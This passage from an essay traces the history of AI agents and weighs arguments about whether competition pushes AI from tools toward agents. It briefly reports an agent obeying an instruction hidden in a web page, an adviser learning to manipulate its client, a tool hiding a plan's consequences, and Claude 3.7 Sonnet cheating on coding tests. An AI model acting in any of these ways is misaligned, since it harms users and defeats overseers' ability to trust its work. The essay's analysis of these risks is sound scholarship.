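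In several cases, including Shakey, Soar and OpenAI's Universe, people wanted an agent before a suitable technique existed. The repeated turn to agents seems to come from people trying again whenever a better technique appears, rather than from the techniques themselves.

Most of the successful agents, including the 1971 version of Shakey, PRS and Voyager, could detect a failure and recover from it. Agents that could not, such as Auto-GPT and the 1969 version of Shakey, often did badly. DQN is the main exception. It could not detect a failed step, but it chose each action from what was on the screen, so after a bad move it chose again from the new screen. That is enough for Breakout, but not for an expense claim, where nothing on the screen may show that a receipt is missing.

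Storing a goal from one step to the next is less common. Maes's mail agent dealt with each message separately, and DQN remembered only the last four frames of its game. Neither needed to store a goal. Shakey, Soar, PRS and the language-model agents did, because their tasks had many steps. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. A language-model agent has to arrange a meeting with someone, finds that person unavailable, and books a meeting with somebody else. A BDI agent committed to meeting the original person could try other days and report failure if none worked.

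Only the loop, of the three features, is present in every case. Long tasks seem to require recovery and lasting goals, whatever technique the agent uses.

### Knowledge, rivals and survival

The cases differ most in where the agents got their knowledge. Programmers wrote it by hand for Shakey, TacAir-Soar, PRS and the softbot. Maes's agents learned by watching users, DQN learned from rewards, and language models learned mostly from text that people had written for other purposes.

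This probably explains more about what the agents could do than any change in the loop. TacAir-Soar needed a large set of rules for one profession. Botti, who dislikes the term "agentic AI", concedes that language models made a real difference here. A traditional BDI agent has a fixed library of plans, whereas a language model can take an instruction nobody anticipated and break it into steps.

Builders seldom compared agents with tools, so it is hard to tell whether agents did better. The best evidence comes from software repair in 2024, when Agentless, a fixed pipeline, beat the open-source agents of the time. Agents have since overtaken pipelines for open-ended programming. Search engines beat softbots without any formal test, and TacAir-Soar had an advantage only because its job was to replace pilots. The remaining cases provide very little evidence either way.

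Few of the older agents lasted. Soar is still in use, but Shakey, OASIS and the softbot are not. Their most useful parts, such as A*, often ended up in tools. More of the language-model agents may last, since people already pay for them, but they are still new.

### Did later builders copy earlier ones?

Two agents may resemble each other because one builder copied the other or because both had to solve the same problem. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan looked for evidence of copying. They compared ten older designs, including Soar, ACT-R and BDI, with 42 recent systems and eight general frameworks for building agents. They gave each resemblance one of four codes:

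| Code | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1, documented lineage | The newer source names the older design and connects it to the mechanism | A language model inside an explicit BDI controller |
| E2, structural migration | There is no such credit, but the newer system has matching stored information and a matching control step | Shepherd, which can return to an earlier point in a run and try another branch, and Soar's substates |
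| E3, functional approximation | Both solve the same control problem, but with different internal organisation | Reflexion, which uses feedback on one attempt to change later ones, and Soar's chunking |
| E4, structural convergence | The parts and connections look alike, with no evidence of transfer | AutoGen, whose agents exchange messages, and Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program whose modules posted partial guesses on a shared "blackboard" |

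Each resemblance gets the first code whose condition it meets. Of the 19 entries in the detailed list, many of which cover several systems, only one is E1, four are E2, 13 are E3 and one is E4. Fan and Lan conclude that modern agents often reached the older mechanisms independently rather than through documented inheritance.

Fan and Lan's comparison with Soar is the most persuasive part of their argument. When Soar can't choose an operator, it identifies the type of impasse, works on it in a separate substate and saves the result as a rule. Different recent systems do each of these things. PALADIN sorts tool errors into types and picks a recovery for each, Shepherd provides a separate branch, and Reflexion saves lessons for later attempts. Fan and Lan found no system that combines all three as Soar does. People solving one problem at a time would be more likely to produce separate systems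 like these than people copying Soar, who would probably have kept more of the steps together.

However, a missing citation doesn't prove independence. A developer may have picked up an idea from a lecture or a colleague without naming the source. Even the "migration" in E2 refers to a similar structure and doesn't require evidence that anything migrated. The rule for E1 is strict. In LIDA, one of the older designs, small processes compete to put information into a "global workspace", which then broadcasts it to the rest of the system. Global Workspace Agents, a recent system, does something very similar, and its name refers to the same idea, but it still gets E2.

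The codes are also provisional, because one person assigned them and a second author has yet to repeat the work. Fan and Lan chose the systems by searching for papers on language-model agents with terms such as "global workspace" and "BDI intention", then keeping those that described a suitable mechanism. Their list therefore can't show how common the resemblances are. It also can't show whether PRS or Siri was an independent invention, since the newer systems all come from the era of language models.

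### SRI and defence money

The older cases are much more closely related. Shakey, PRS and CALO all came from SRI. *Reasoning and planning in dynamic domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) explains that the work was meant to avoid a fault of previous planners, which committed to too much before acting. PRS was partly a reaction against the kind of planning that Shakey used, and was therefore still shaped by it.

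Georgeff then took the PRS design with him to Australia. When he and Ingrand applied PRS to the space shuttle in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Ingrand was at SRI and Georgeff had moved to the Australian AI Institute. OASIS followed in Australia.

CALO combined two lines of work that had begun separately. Its task manager was a BDI system, and its method for coordinating several people's assistants descended from STEAM, Milind Tambe's system for teams of Soar agents. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* explains that STEAM was built around joint intentions, which are commitments that the members of a team share. Tambe worked on CALO, as did Martha Pollack, who had helped turn Bratman's philosophy into a design for agents.

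American defence agencies also funded several of these projects. DARPA paid for Shakey, TacAir-Soar and CALO, and the Office of Naval Research helped to pay for PRS. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) describes DARPA's long effort to get researchers to build complete systems. Left to themselves, researchers tended to specialise in areas such as vision, speech or planning, so DARPA periodically pushed them to combine these abilities again. Brachman and his co-authors think this kind of work usually needs an outside push, such as a large, well-funded research challenge.

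If Brachman and his co-authors are right, their account weakens the case for a general pressure toward agents, because researchers who were already heading that way wouldn't have needed so much encouragement. But they worked at DARPA, so they may overestimate how much the agency's encouragement mattered. Pressure from customers or competitors could also exist without affecting academic researchers much.

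Shared funding is weaker evidence of inheritance than shared people. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), AI's growth depended largely on public money, and most of the federal support came from DARPA and related bodies. Almost any group of American AI projects from that period would therefore share some of this funding, even if some of them built tools rather than agents. For example, DARPA funded the computerised repair adviser that followed Shakey.

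### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton, who was in the audience, pointed out that some of the societies might have got their customs from the same source. If ten neighbouring peoples copied a rule from one another, they provide closer to one piece of evidence than ten about what causes the rule. This is now known as Galton's problem.

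One solution is to count close relatives only once. George Murdock, another anthropologist, sorted about 1,200 societies into roughly 200 groups and used these to put together a sample of 186 relatively independent cultures. A similar sorting of the agents might look like this:

| Family | Members | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and BDI | Shakey, PRS, OASIS, the softbot, CALO, Siri | SRI, and methods descended from STRIPS or PRS |
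| Soar | Soar, TacAir-Soar | The same architecture and developers |
| Learning agents | DQN, AlphaGo, World of Bits, language-model agents, computer-use agents | Reinforcement learning, OpenAI's early projects and some of the same people |

This leaves about three independent cases instead of seven, though the number depends on how strong a connection must be to merge two cases. One could defend a count of two, because Shakey and Soar both took means-ends analysis from the General Problem Solver and both received ARPA funding. One could also defend five, because Maes's mail agent doesn't really belong to any of these families, and the first language-model agents started from a text predictor, which owed little to Atari games.

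There may be fewer than three independent cases for explaining why people want agents, because the builders all belonged to the same research field and many of them knew the same stories about robots.

Galton's problem matters less for the question of whether agents work. People may build agents because others did, but that doesn't change how well the agents perform on a test. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, fixed more software problems with SWE-agent's loop than with a single attempt. A few more careful comparisons between agents and tools would be better evidence on this question than another ten examples of people building agents.

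### Relabelled or reinvented?

Some researchers from the older field of agents and multi-agent systems think that developers of "agentic AI" are repeating that field's work. Botti argues that the term merely renames something familiar. IBM, for instance, has illustrated agentic AI with a home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances, which Botti points out is an ordinary multi-agent system. Botti also warns that people who don't know the earlier research will waste time solving the same problems again. Bădică and colleagues agree with both points.

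Dignum and Dignum go through ten ideas from the older field and judge how far today's agents use them:

| Missing or rarely used | Present in a limited form |
|---|---|
| Explicit beliefs, desires and intentions | Communication protocols |
| Incentives designed to produce good group behaviour | Joint planning |
| Negotiation and argument | Game theory |
| Social norms and roles | Models of what other agents believe |
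| Trust based on past behaviour | |
| Voting | |

They put some of the blame on their own field, which they say failed to communicate its work.

The two complaints support different explanations of the recent turn to agents. If agentic AI is only a new name, part of the turn is a change in vocabulary. If developers rebuilt old mechanisms without knowing about them, they invented those mechanisms independently rather than inheriting them.

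The new systems run agent loops and can do things that the old ones couldn't, so relabelling can't fully explain the return to agents. Reinvention seems more plausible. Most of the ideas missing from current agents concern how agents with different interests should deal with each other. A coding agent that works for one person has little use for voting or negotiation, but it needs memory, a plan and some way to check its work, and developers have repeatedly built these.

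This is evidence that people who build agents end up needing similar parts, but it doesn't show that AI developers in general end up wanting agents, which is a much bigger claim. The critics may also overestimate how much developers have forgotten. Someone who has never read Rao and Georgeff could still have learned the agent loop from Russell and Norvig's textbook.

### What a history of agents leaves out

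All seven cases involve an agent because that was the criterion for including them. Someone writing a history of image recognition would likewise find image recognition in every period.

SRI's accounts of its own work are an example of this selection. For the 60th anniversary of its AI Center, SRI (2026) told a story that leads from Shakey to CALO and then to Siri. The story leaves out FASTUS, which extracts information from text, and BioCyc, a family of biological databases and tools with more than 11,000 licensed users, though SRI's general page *Artificial Intelligence Center* lists both. Both are tools, and one could write a good history of the same laboratory using them and no agents.

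Histories also tend to leave out failures. Brachman and colleagues highlight six DARPA efforts to combine several abilities in one system, only some of which are well known today:

| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shakey, 1966–1972 | DARPA stopped the funding, but several algorithms survived |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, 1984–1988 | It drove across country at up to 5 km/h and completed about 75% of its test routes before DARPA cancelled it |
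| Pilot's Associate, 1980s | Its five expert systems at first gave pilots conflicting advice, and it never reached them as a finished product |
| Command Post of the Future, from the late 1990s | The Army adopted it, but as a shared display without most of the planned AI |
| Grand Challenges, 2004–2007 | Sebastian Thrun and other veterans of the races started Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo |
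| Personalized Assistant that Learns, from 2003 | It led to Siri |

Two of the six projects led to agents that many people have used, though one of these, Siri, barely counts as an agent. The Command Post also succeeded, but mostly as a tool. The full record is probably worse, because people from DARPA chose to write about these projects.

A fair sample would start with techniques instead of agents. One could take the most cited AI methods from each five-year period, without considering their uses, and follow each for ten years. The list would include theorem provers and language models, but also hidden Markov models, which people used for speech recognition, and support vector machines, which sort things into categories. A survey of cognitive architectures would be a poor starting point because the designers of such architectures usually had agents in mind.

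For each method, the researchers would record cancelled projects as well as successful ones, and estimate what share of the spending and practical use went to agents. Asking whether anyone had ever built an agent with the method wouldn't be enough, because thousands of people work on AI and somebody has probably built one with almost every method. The researchers would count closely related methods as one, as in Murdock's sample, and at least two people would classify each case separately.

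MYCIN, R1 and AlphaFold suggest that such a sample would include quite a few techniques that stayed mostly in tools, but these examples were also handpicked, so they can't show how many.

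## Does competition push AI toward agents? Arguments and replies

The seven cases show that people keep building agents, but not whether competition would have made them do it. Gwern argued in 2016 that it would, because agents would be more useful than tools and better at learning. Holden Karnofsky, Eric Drexler and Boaz Barak have all defended a larger role for systems that aren't agents, and Yoshua Bengio is trying to build a very capable non-agent system.

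### Human review as a bottleneck

Suppose an AI system drafts replies to customers, and an employee checks each draft before it goes out. A faster AI helps only up to a point, because the employee still needs the same time to read. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole computer, gives the limit. If review takes a fraction *s* of the total time and everything else becomes *k* times as fast, then

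*speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)*

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*s* but never exceeds it. If review takes a tenth of the time, the process can become at most ten times as fast. If it takes half the time, the limit is two. A one-hour job that starts with 30 minutes of AI work and 30 minutes of review would change like this:

| Speed of the AI | AI work | Review | Total | Speed-up so far | Further speed-up from dropping review |
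|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 min | 30 min | 60 min | – | 2 times |
| 2 times as fast | 15 min | 30 min | 45 min | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 10 times as fast | 3 min | 30 min | 33 min | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 100 times as fast | 0.3 min | 30 min | 30.3 min | 2.0 times | 101 times |

The last column shows why Gwern expects the pressure to grow. As AI improves, a firm gains more by dropping human review, and the firm might eventually accept a less accurate system that nobody has to check. Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade couldn't compete. The same speed makes accidents hard to stop. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

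Reviewers can also stop being useful. In advanced chess, people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program suggested several moves and the person picked one. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, even mistakes like clicking on the wrong square.

However, firms can reduce review time, which the calculation treats as fixed. They can check only a sample, or have another program do the first check, as OpenAI does with Auto-review. They can also hire more reviewers, which wouldn't shorten any single job but would let them finish more jobs a day.

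A firm also gains from dropping review only if it saves more than the extra mistakes cost. Suppose half an hour of review costs $30 and catches a serious error in one job out of a hundred. If the error would have cost $1,000, review prevents an average loss of only $10 per job and isn't worth paying for. If it would have cost $100,000, review prevents an average loss of $1,000 per job, and the firm should keep checking until such errors are about 30 times rarer.

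Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. For example, Gwern doubted that human pilots still made flights safer overall, but a decade later airliners still have two. AlphaFold is an exception for a different reason. The slow step is the biologists' laboratory work, and a more autonomous predictor wouldn't speed that up.

### Learning by choosing the data

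Gwern puts more weight on the claim that agents learn better. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000°C at which a new glue fails. If it tests random temperatures, it will need roughly 1,000 tests to get two close enough on either side of the answer. If it instead starts at 500°C, goes to 750°C if the glue holds or 250°C if it fails, and keeps halving the range, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If *ε* is the acceptable error as a fraction of the range, choosing each test based on earlier results cuts the number of tests from roughly 1/*ε* to roughly log(1/*ε*). Few real problems are this simple, so the gain is usually smaller.

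In the same way, a neural network can learn to choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to work on a hard question and which examples to train on. A model that acts also produces data that nobody would otherwise have collected. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained only on their records may not learn how to recover from one.

These are good reasons to let software make choices, but many of the choices have little to do with agents as defined here. A network that gives more weight to some words in a sentence hasn't acted on its surroundings. A program that ran the glue tests itself would have an agent loop, but a technician following its advice could run ten tests almost as quickly. But when learning takes millions of trials, it becomes impractical to involve a person.

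Gwern cites AlphaGo as an example, saying it became superhuman through self-play. But in DeepMind's own measurements, much of AlphaGo's strength came from search, so AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, is better evidence for self-play.

But a system can learn as an agent and then work as a tool. Go players now study with programs that learned by self-play, which they use only to suggest moves. And some of the most capable systems did most of their learning without acting. AlphaFold learned from an archive of known structures, and language models got most of their knowledge from existing text. People had already done the exploring that produced this data.

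### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, which would make it a tool. Its options therefore include all of a tool's options and some more:

*best result from answering or acting ≥ best result from answering only*

This is mathematically correct, since extra options can't lower a maximum. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and people have to use the ones they can build. Gwern names two assumptions, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and that it operates long enough to make up for what it loses by trying things out.

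The assumption about data failed for ReAct, which did slightly worse on HotpotQA than the same model reasoning from memory. ReAct could in principle have relied on its memory too, but nobody had trained it to recognise when a search would make its answer worse.

The proof also doesn't account for cost. In 2024 SWE-agent cost more than Agentless and solved fewer problems. Gwern admits that agents can be harder to build and much more expensive to train, but expects them to do better in the end. Agents did eventually do better at open-ended programming.

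The proof also doesn't account for risk. An extra option is harmless only if the agent reliably avoids using it when it shouldn't. An agent with access to someone's bank account can leave the money alone, but if it follows an instruction hidden in a web page, the user could lose money that a tool could never have spent.

### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, makes a stranger argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose a shop owner asks a very capable tool for the best way to keep the shelves stocked, using the staff, money and equipment available. The tool is part of that equipment, and it may be better at ordering goods than anyone on the staff. The best plan could be to turn it into an agent with the goal of keeping the shelves full. This plan gets better as the tool becomes more capable, and the same reasoning applies to almost any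 other goal.

The plan might be less explicit. It could involve copying the software into another system. Or the owner might consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that the tool would in practice be running the shop.

In the comments, one reader objected that a tool told to do a limited job and stop wouldn't become a lasting agent, because a lasting agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong replied that the tool could suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan could still be to make it an agent. Another reader expected future tools to develop gradually from earlier ones that had stayed tools, and thought Armstrong should first define the point at which a tool becomes an agent.

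Armstrong's argument works only if the tool includes itself among the available resources, which Google Maps doesn't do when it plans a route. A person also has to accept the plan. Armstrong worries that a tool might hide the plan's consequences, but whether it would depends on how its developers designed its goals.

None of the cases tests the argument, because people kept turning tools into agents without needing a tool to suggest it. For example, GitHub's developers decided to give Copilot an agent mode. One of Armstrong's readers described the move from question-answerer to tool to agent as the natural course of automation, which is closer to what happened.

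### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI partly because nearly all the software of 2012 could run as a tool. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring each one before acting. If so, a programmer could keep the list and the scores and leave out the instruction to act. People could then look at the system's reasoning and safely test a goal before giving it to an agent.

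*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints this part of his essay for discussion, includes his replies to critics. Some thought that an AI able to improve itself would inevitably become an agent. Karnofsky answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool. Others thought people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that developers this reckless would probably ignore any theory of safe agents, so the sensible response would be security measures to stop them.

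This last reply is reasonable safety advice, but it doesn't show that people would stick to tools. A commenter on the post listed self-driving cars, trading programs, autopilots and guided missiles, and predicted that tools wouldn't remain tools for long.

Karnofsky was largely right that developers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out. DQN fits his description almost exactly, because its network scores the possible actions and a separate program carries one out. A scaffold can likewise show a language model's command to the user instead of running it. But the model usually doesn't produce a full list of options with the likely results of each, so the user sees less of the reasoning than Karnofsky hoped.

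The separation also has drawbacks. DQN acted too quickly for a person to approve each move. A coding agent needs the result of one command before it can choose the next, so a user who refuses to run its commands also deprives it of information. Karnofsky showed that people could keep AI systems as tools, but he underestimated how much they would give up by doing so.

### Drexler's bounded services

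Another alternative comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. The collection as a whole would be general because one of the services would develop new ones.

Drexler opposed the assumption that progress must lead to a single agent that improves itself and pursues broad goals of its own. He did not oppose agents as such, and one with a bounded job, such as a self-driving car, fits his picture. He argued that armies and companies want results, and that a collection of services could deliver the same results as a single agent while letting people test and replace each part.

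He also had an answer to the problem of slow human review. In AI research, he distinguished between three roles for people:

- **Participation** means doing part of the work, so it can cause delays.
- **Guidance** means setting objectives and judging results, which can happen while the research continues.
- **Monitoring** means watching for danger and stepping in if necessary, which needn't hold anything up either.

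Only a person's participation, not their monitoring, counts toward *s* in Amdahl's law. This weakens Gwern's argument where mistakes can be corrected later, as in basic research that doesn't directly affect the outside world. It is a weaker reply for an agent that sends e-mails or moves money, because a person who is only monitoring may notice a mistake too late. Drexler limited the claim to basic research.

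Outside the laboratory, he thought speed would matter mainly in tactics. A missile defence system has to respond faster than a person can, so competition will favour handing it control. Strategic decisions are slower, and an AI that can make an excellent one can also suggest several excellent options and give a leader time to choose. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy includes very fast responses.

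Drexler also partly answered Armstrong's worry about misleading advice. Suppose an adviser can recommend one of two plans:

| Plan | Value if the client follows it | Chance that the client follows it | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| B | 7 | 90% | 6.3 |

If developers reward the adviser for the results it brings about, it should recommend B, and it could do even better by learning to manipulate the client. If they reward it for the value a plan would have if the client followed it, it should recommend A, and it would gain nothing from manipulation. The second kind of reward wouldn't stop an adviser from honestly recommending an agent. Drexler also warned that competition may favour advice that people like over advice that helps them.

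Drexler was partly wrong about the structure of AI systems. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though he saw limited extra value in them. His description of how people would use AI has been more accurate. Most agents in 2026 still work on a task someone has given them and stop when they finish. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots fit that description less well, since they have a wide range of tasks and can start some without being asked.

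### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, wrote *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* in 2023, when many people were trying to turn GPT-4 into an agent. He points out that he could lift more than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk if he drove a forklift, but the strength would belong to the combination of driver and machine. In the same way, a language model could add intelligence to whoever uses it, whether a person or an agent, without having goals of its own.

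Barak agrees that people will build useful agents, but he argues that the agents' intelligence will come mostly from training the underlying model to predict text. By his estimate, that training used about 99.9% of the computing power behind a model like GPT-3.5. The further training that made it a useful chatbot was small by comparison, and he thinks much the same would be true of turning GPT-4 into a stock-trading agent.

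He thinks this is unavoidable if intelligence depends on the amount of training, because prediction gives the model something to learn from at every step, while an agent has to act and wait. His example is a model with 3.6 trillion training steps. If each step required a one-minute task, training would take nearly 7 million years, or about seven years with a million copies working at once.

Web agents did much better once developers built them on text predictors, which supports his argument. But a small share of the computing power can make a large difference to what a system does. SWE-agent's loop, for example, helped GPT-4 Turbo fix many more software problems without further training. Companies have also put much more computing power into reinforcement learning since 2023, so the 99.9% figure is probably out of date.

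One commenter agreed that predicting text gives a model intelligence without much agency. But the commenter added that such a model is very easy to turn into an agent, as Auto-GPT had shown, and that competition gives people a reason to do it. Barak's argument doesn't conflict with this. If most of the effort goes into the predictor, building an agent on top of it takes relatively little more, so the predictor may even make agents more common.

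### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks companies should not build very capable agents until they know how to control them. In 2025 he and several colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI. Its two main parts would be a model that develops theories to explain what it observes and a model that uses those theories to answer questions. Neither would have goals in the outside world.

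It would also keep several theories in mind instead of betting on the likeliest. Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a folder. Scientist AI thinks there is a 70% chance that the folder is a spare copy, in which case deleting it has a 1% chance of doing harm. There is a 30% chance that it is the only copy, and deleting it would then do harm 90% of the time. The overall estimate is

*0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.277*

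A system that relied only on the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 1% and let the agent continue. Scientist AI would estimate it at about 28%, and a simple program could then block the action. Bengio and his colleagues hope to use Scientist AI as this kind of guardrail and to help human scientists.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would work alongside agents rather than replace them. If it were fast and reliable, it could reduce the need for human review, which would make agents more attractive to companies. Gwern's argument about data applies more directly to Scientist AI as a research assistant, since scientists learn a great deal by experimenting. It could suggest experiments for people to run, but this would be slow in fields that need thousands of experiments.

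In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit organisation in Montreal, to develop the idea. At the end of 2026 it was still a research programme, while the leading companies were training their best models to act. The idea's lack of commercial success so far is weak evidence against it, because LawZero started with about $30 million, a tiny amount compared with what those companies spend.

### Dafoe on competition and choice

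These arguments raise an older question about whether people control technology. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Allan Dafoe described two traditions. Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s treated technology as a force that drives society regardless of what people want. Later sociologists studied how particular inventions came about and found people arguing, changing their minds and trying designs that failed. For example, nobody knew in advance what a bicycle would look like. The sociologists concluded that people make these choices and are responsible for them.

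Dafoe studied this dispute for his doctorate and now directs work on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He thinks both sides can be right, but on different scales. A close look at one invention will reveal many choices, whereas a long view shows trends that no individual seems able to change. He explains the trends by competition between companies and between armed states:

1. A new technology makes something possible. Most groups can ignore it.
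2. One group uses it in a way that gives it an advantage.
3. The others copy that group or lose customers, money or territory to it.
4. After enough time, most of the surviving groups use the technology, even if many of them would have preferred a world without it.

An older saying has it that technology only opens a door. Dafoe's reply is that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

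Those who disagree with Dafoe reasonably object that calling agents inevitable can let developers avoid responsibility for building them and may discourage others from suggesting alternatives. Dafoe replies that people need a realistic idea of where their efforts will have a lasting effect. Persuading one company to give up a profitable product may achieve little if its rivals take over the customers, while a rule that applies to all of them could make a lasting difference.

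Dafoe's mechanism can create a strong tendency without making any particular outcome certain. It needs rivals, a real advantage and enough time for the advantage to matter. It doesn't always favour agents. In the 1990s, competition favoured search engines over softbots because search engines worked better. Shakey had no commercial rivals, so competition can't explain why SRI built it.

Competition explains the recent agents better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build agents because customers want them and investors are excited about them. It cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and similar announcements from Microsoft, Google and xAI. These statements show that the companies were competing to build agents, but not that the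 agents were already better, since a company can attract investment by promising agents even if they work badly, at least for a while.

The same page also claims that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective, even if their developers only want a tool. Its evidence includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. This shows that training can produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody wanted. But Anthropic reported the cheating in coding agents, which already ran in a loop with a task to complete, so the example doesn't show that a system like AlphaFold would start acting like an agent if it became more accurate.

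### The predictions at the end of 2026

Some of these claims are now old enough to check, though the people who made them didn't always say what would count as success:

| Claim | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gwern: people will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse | Held for open-ended programming, but not for protein prediction |
| Gwern: agents will learn better than tools | Held for Go and for using computers, but language models still got most of their knowledge from fixed text |
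| Armstrong: a tool's best plan may be to become an agent | Not tested |
| Karnofsky: developers can leave out the step of acting | Held, at a growing cost in speed and feedback |
| Karnofsky: advanced AI will normally be a tool | Failed for the leading models, though many people still use them mainly for answers and drafts |
| Drexler: general ability will come from many specialised services | Mostly failed, because single models became general |
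| Drexler: people will keep strategic decisions for themselves | Held so far, but without a serious test |
| Barak: prediction supplies most of an agent's intelligence | Held in 2023, less certain since |
| Bengio: a system without goals can be as useful to science as an agent | Not tested |

Gwern's economic prediction was most accurate in fields where results were easy to check and mistakes were easy to undo. Programming is one of those fields, so its quick adoption of agents may not be typical.

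If agents are ahead, the history doesn't show whether this is because they are the better design or because they received more money and attention. Since about 2024, the largest AI companies have spent heavily on training models to act, and nobody has spent a similar amount on a general system designed to remain a tool. A fair test would give two teams similar budgets and the same job, with one building an agent and the other building a tool with fast human review.

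It is also too early to know how well a rule against certain agents would hold. Airliners still have pilots because regulators require them, and every airline must follow the same rule. Companies that sell AI agents operate in many countries, and a country that restricted agents might lose business to one that didn't. Dafoe's account predicts strong pressure to weaken such a rule if agents give their users a large advantage, but little if the advantage is small.
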